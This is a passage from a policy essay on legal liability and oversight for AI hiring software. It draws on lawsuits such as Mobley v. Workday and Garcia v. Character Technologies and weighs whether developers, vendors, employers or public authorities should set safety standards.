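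Air Canada had to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it supports holding the supermarket responsible for what its software tells applicants, because it concerned a company that gave false information to its own customer. It does not settle what the vendor or the model's developer might owe those applicants.

*Mobley v. Workday* is closer to the hiring example. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours of his application, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). He and other applicants sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its tools disadvantage people because of race, sex, age or disability.

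Workday replies that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes", according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that harm a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

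Judge Lin also accepted that a vendor may be liable as an employer's agent. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), she ruled this way partly to avoid loopholes in liability. In the supermarket example, the chain could blame the software for a biased ranking while the vendor blamed the chain for relying on it. In June 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that it could not be liable under California law unless its customer was. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that an agent can be directly liable for its own discriminatory conduct when it performs hiring functions for an employer. Lin has not decided whether Workday performed such functions or whether its tools discriminate.

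More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, which Judge Lin provisionally allowed to proceed collectively in May 2025. In September 2026 the applicants asked her to certify much larger classes. Their main argument, according to Duane Morris, is that Workday applied the same screening logic across employers, so a court can decide its effects once for everyone.

On 10 November Workday opposed the larger classes and asked the judge to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed features and that each employer chooses whether to switch them on. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened most of the people who joined. Judge Lin has scheduled a hearing for 9 March 2027.

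Workday points out that the applicants report the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because people who sue over rejections have mostly been rejected, whichever software the employer used. Their accounts therefore cannot show whether a feature raised the rejection rate. Workday has a stronger objection to the applicants' expert, who did not analyse age because the data the applicants obtained from Workday did not include it. If nobody recorded ages, neither side can easily show how the software affected older applicants.

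Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report, adds that such lawsuits are rare partly because many applicants do not know an employer used AI. Without a duty to tell them, the people best placed to complain may not know that there is anything to complain about.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a company that both built a chatbot and offered it directly to the public. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024, alleging that Character.AI's chatbot had contributed to the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, and also let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component.

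The parties settled in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or, for good cause, reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants, who included Character.AI's founders, also settled four related cases. No jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the death. The May ruling still gives the developer of a general model a reason to worry about products built on it, but a court could treat a model that ranks CVs differently from an app that talks to children.

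Of the three cases, only *Moffatt* ended in a final decision on who was responsible, and none set a maximum error rate. A lawsuit also comes after the injury. It can make the vendor more careful next time, but by then the applicant has usually found another job or gone without one.

### Who should judge whether the tool is safe enough

Developers are best placed to understand how the technology fails. The model's developer can see the same weakness appear in hiring, insurance and customer service, while each deployer sees only a single strange result. The developer can also compare versions, examine the training and repair the model. The vendor can find small differences between groups that a single employer would miss. If the chain made the judgement without the developer and vendor, it might test only for failures it had already thought of.

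But the developer and the vendor earn money when the chain buys the tool, and under Article 9 the vendor can choose both the test and the passing score. They also can't learn from their general knowledge that this chain's managers never read past the tenth name. They should have to disclose failure modes and prove their claims about the product. Their general knowledge is a good reason to rely on their evidence, but it doesn't justify letting them decide how many rejected applicants are acceptable.

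The supermarket can argue, more practically, that it knows its applicants and recruiters and can find out how many good people the old process loses. It can also judge a tool safe for sorting warehouse applications in one region but not for choosing trainee managers. A distant authority that applied one limit to every employer might forbid a tool that does better than one chain's careless recruiters, or allow one that does worse than another chain's careful recruiters.

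The chain's knowledge of the setting makes a local trial essential, but the chain also has a stake in the result. It saves the recruiters' wages, while the applicant loses the job. A small employer may also have neither a statistician nor enough applications to detect a problem.

Only public authorities have a mandate to decide on behalf of people who signed none of the contracts. They can demand data from all three companies, hold competing vendors to the same standard, and require independent audits. Illinois enacted an AI audit law in July 2026. How much an audit helps the applicants depends on what the auditor examines. An audit of a model developer's safety procedures would reveal little about the supermarket's rankings.

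Even an audit of the hiring tool can measure the wrong thing. New York City has required independent bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. The auditor compares how often the tool selects or favourably scores people of different sexes and races. A tool that chose applicants at random would do well on that comparison but be useless for finding good ones. The city also does not require auditors to compare age groups, so they would not have to look for the kind of discrimination that the 15,000 people in *Mobley* allege.

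The main objection to leaving the judgement to authorities is that they are slow, know less about the systems and change course with politics. The EU postponed its hiring rules by 16 months, days before they were due to apply. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, supported Mobley's claim early on. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC's guidance on AI and disparate impact was later deleted, and that President Trump ordered the agency in April 2025 to stop using that theory. Private plaintiffs can still use it, so the lawsuit continues.

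These objections are convincing against having officials approve every hiring tool, but less so against having them set a minimum standard. An authority doesn't need to understand how a model works internally to require a large employer to measure how many qualified applicants its tool rejects, compare the result with its recruiters' record, and stop using the tool if it does worse. The vendor would still have to show how the product performs in general, and the chain would have to show how it performs on its own forms. An authority might set the standard badly, but applicants could at least find out what it was and vote against the people who chose it.
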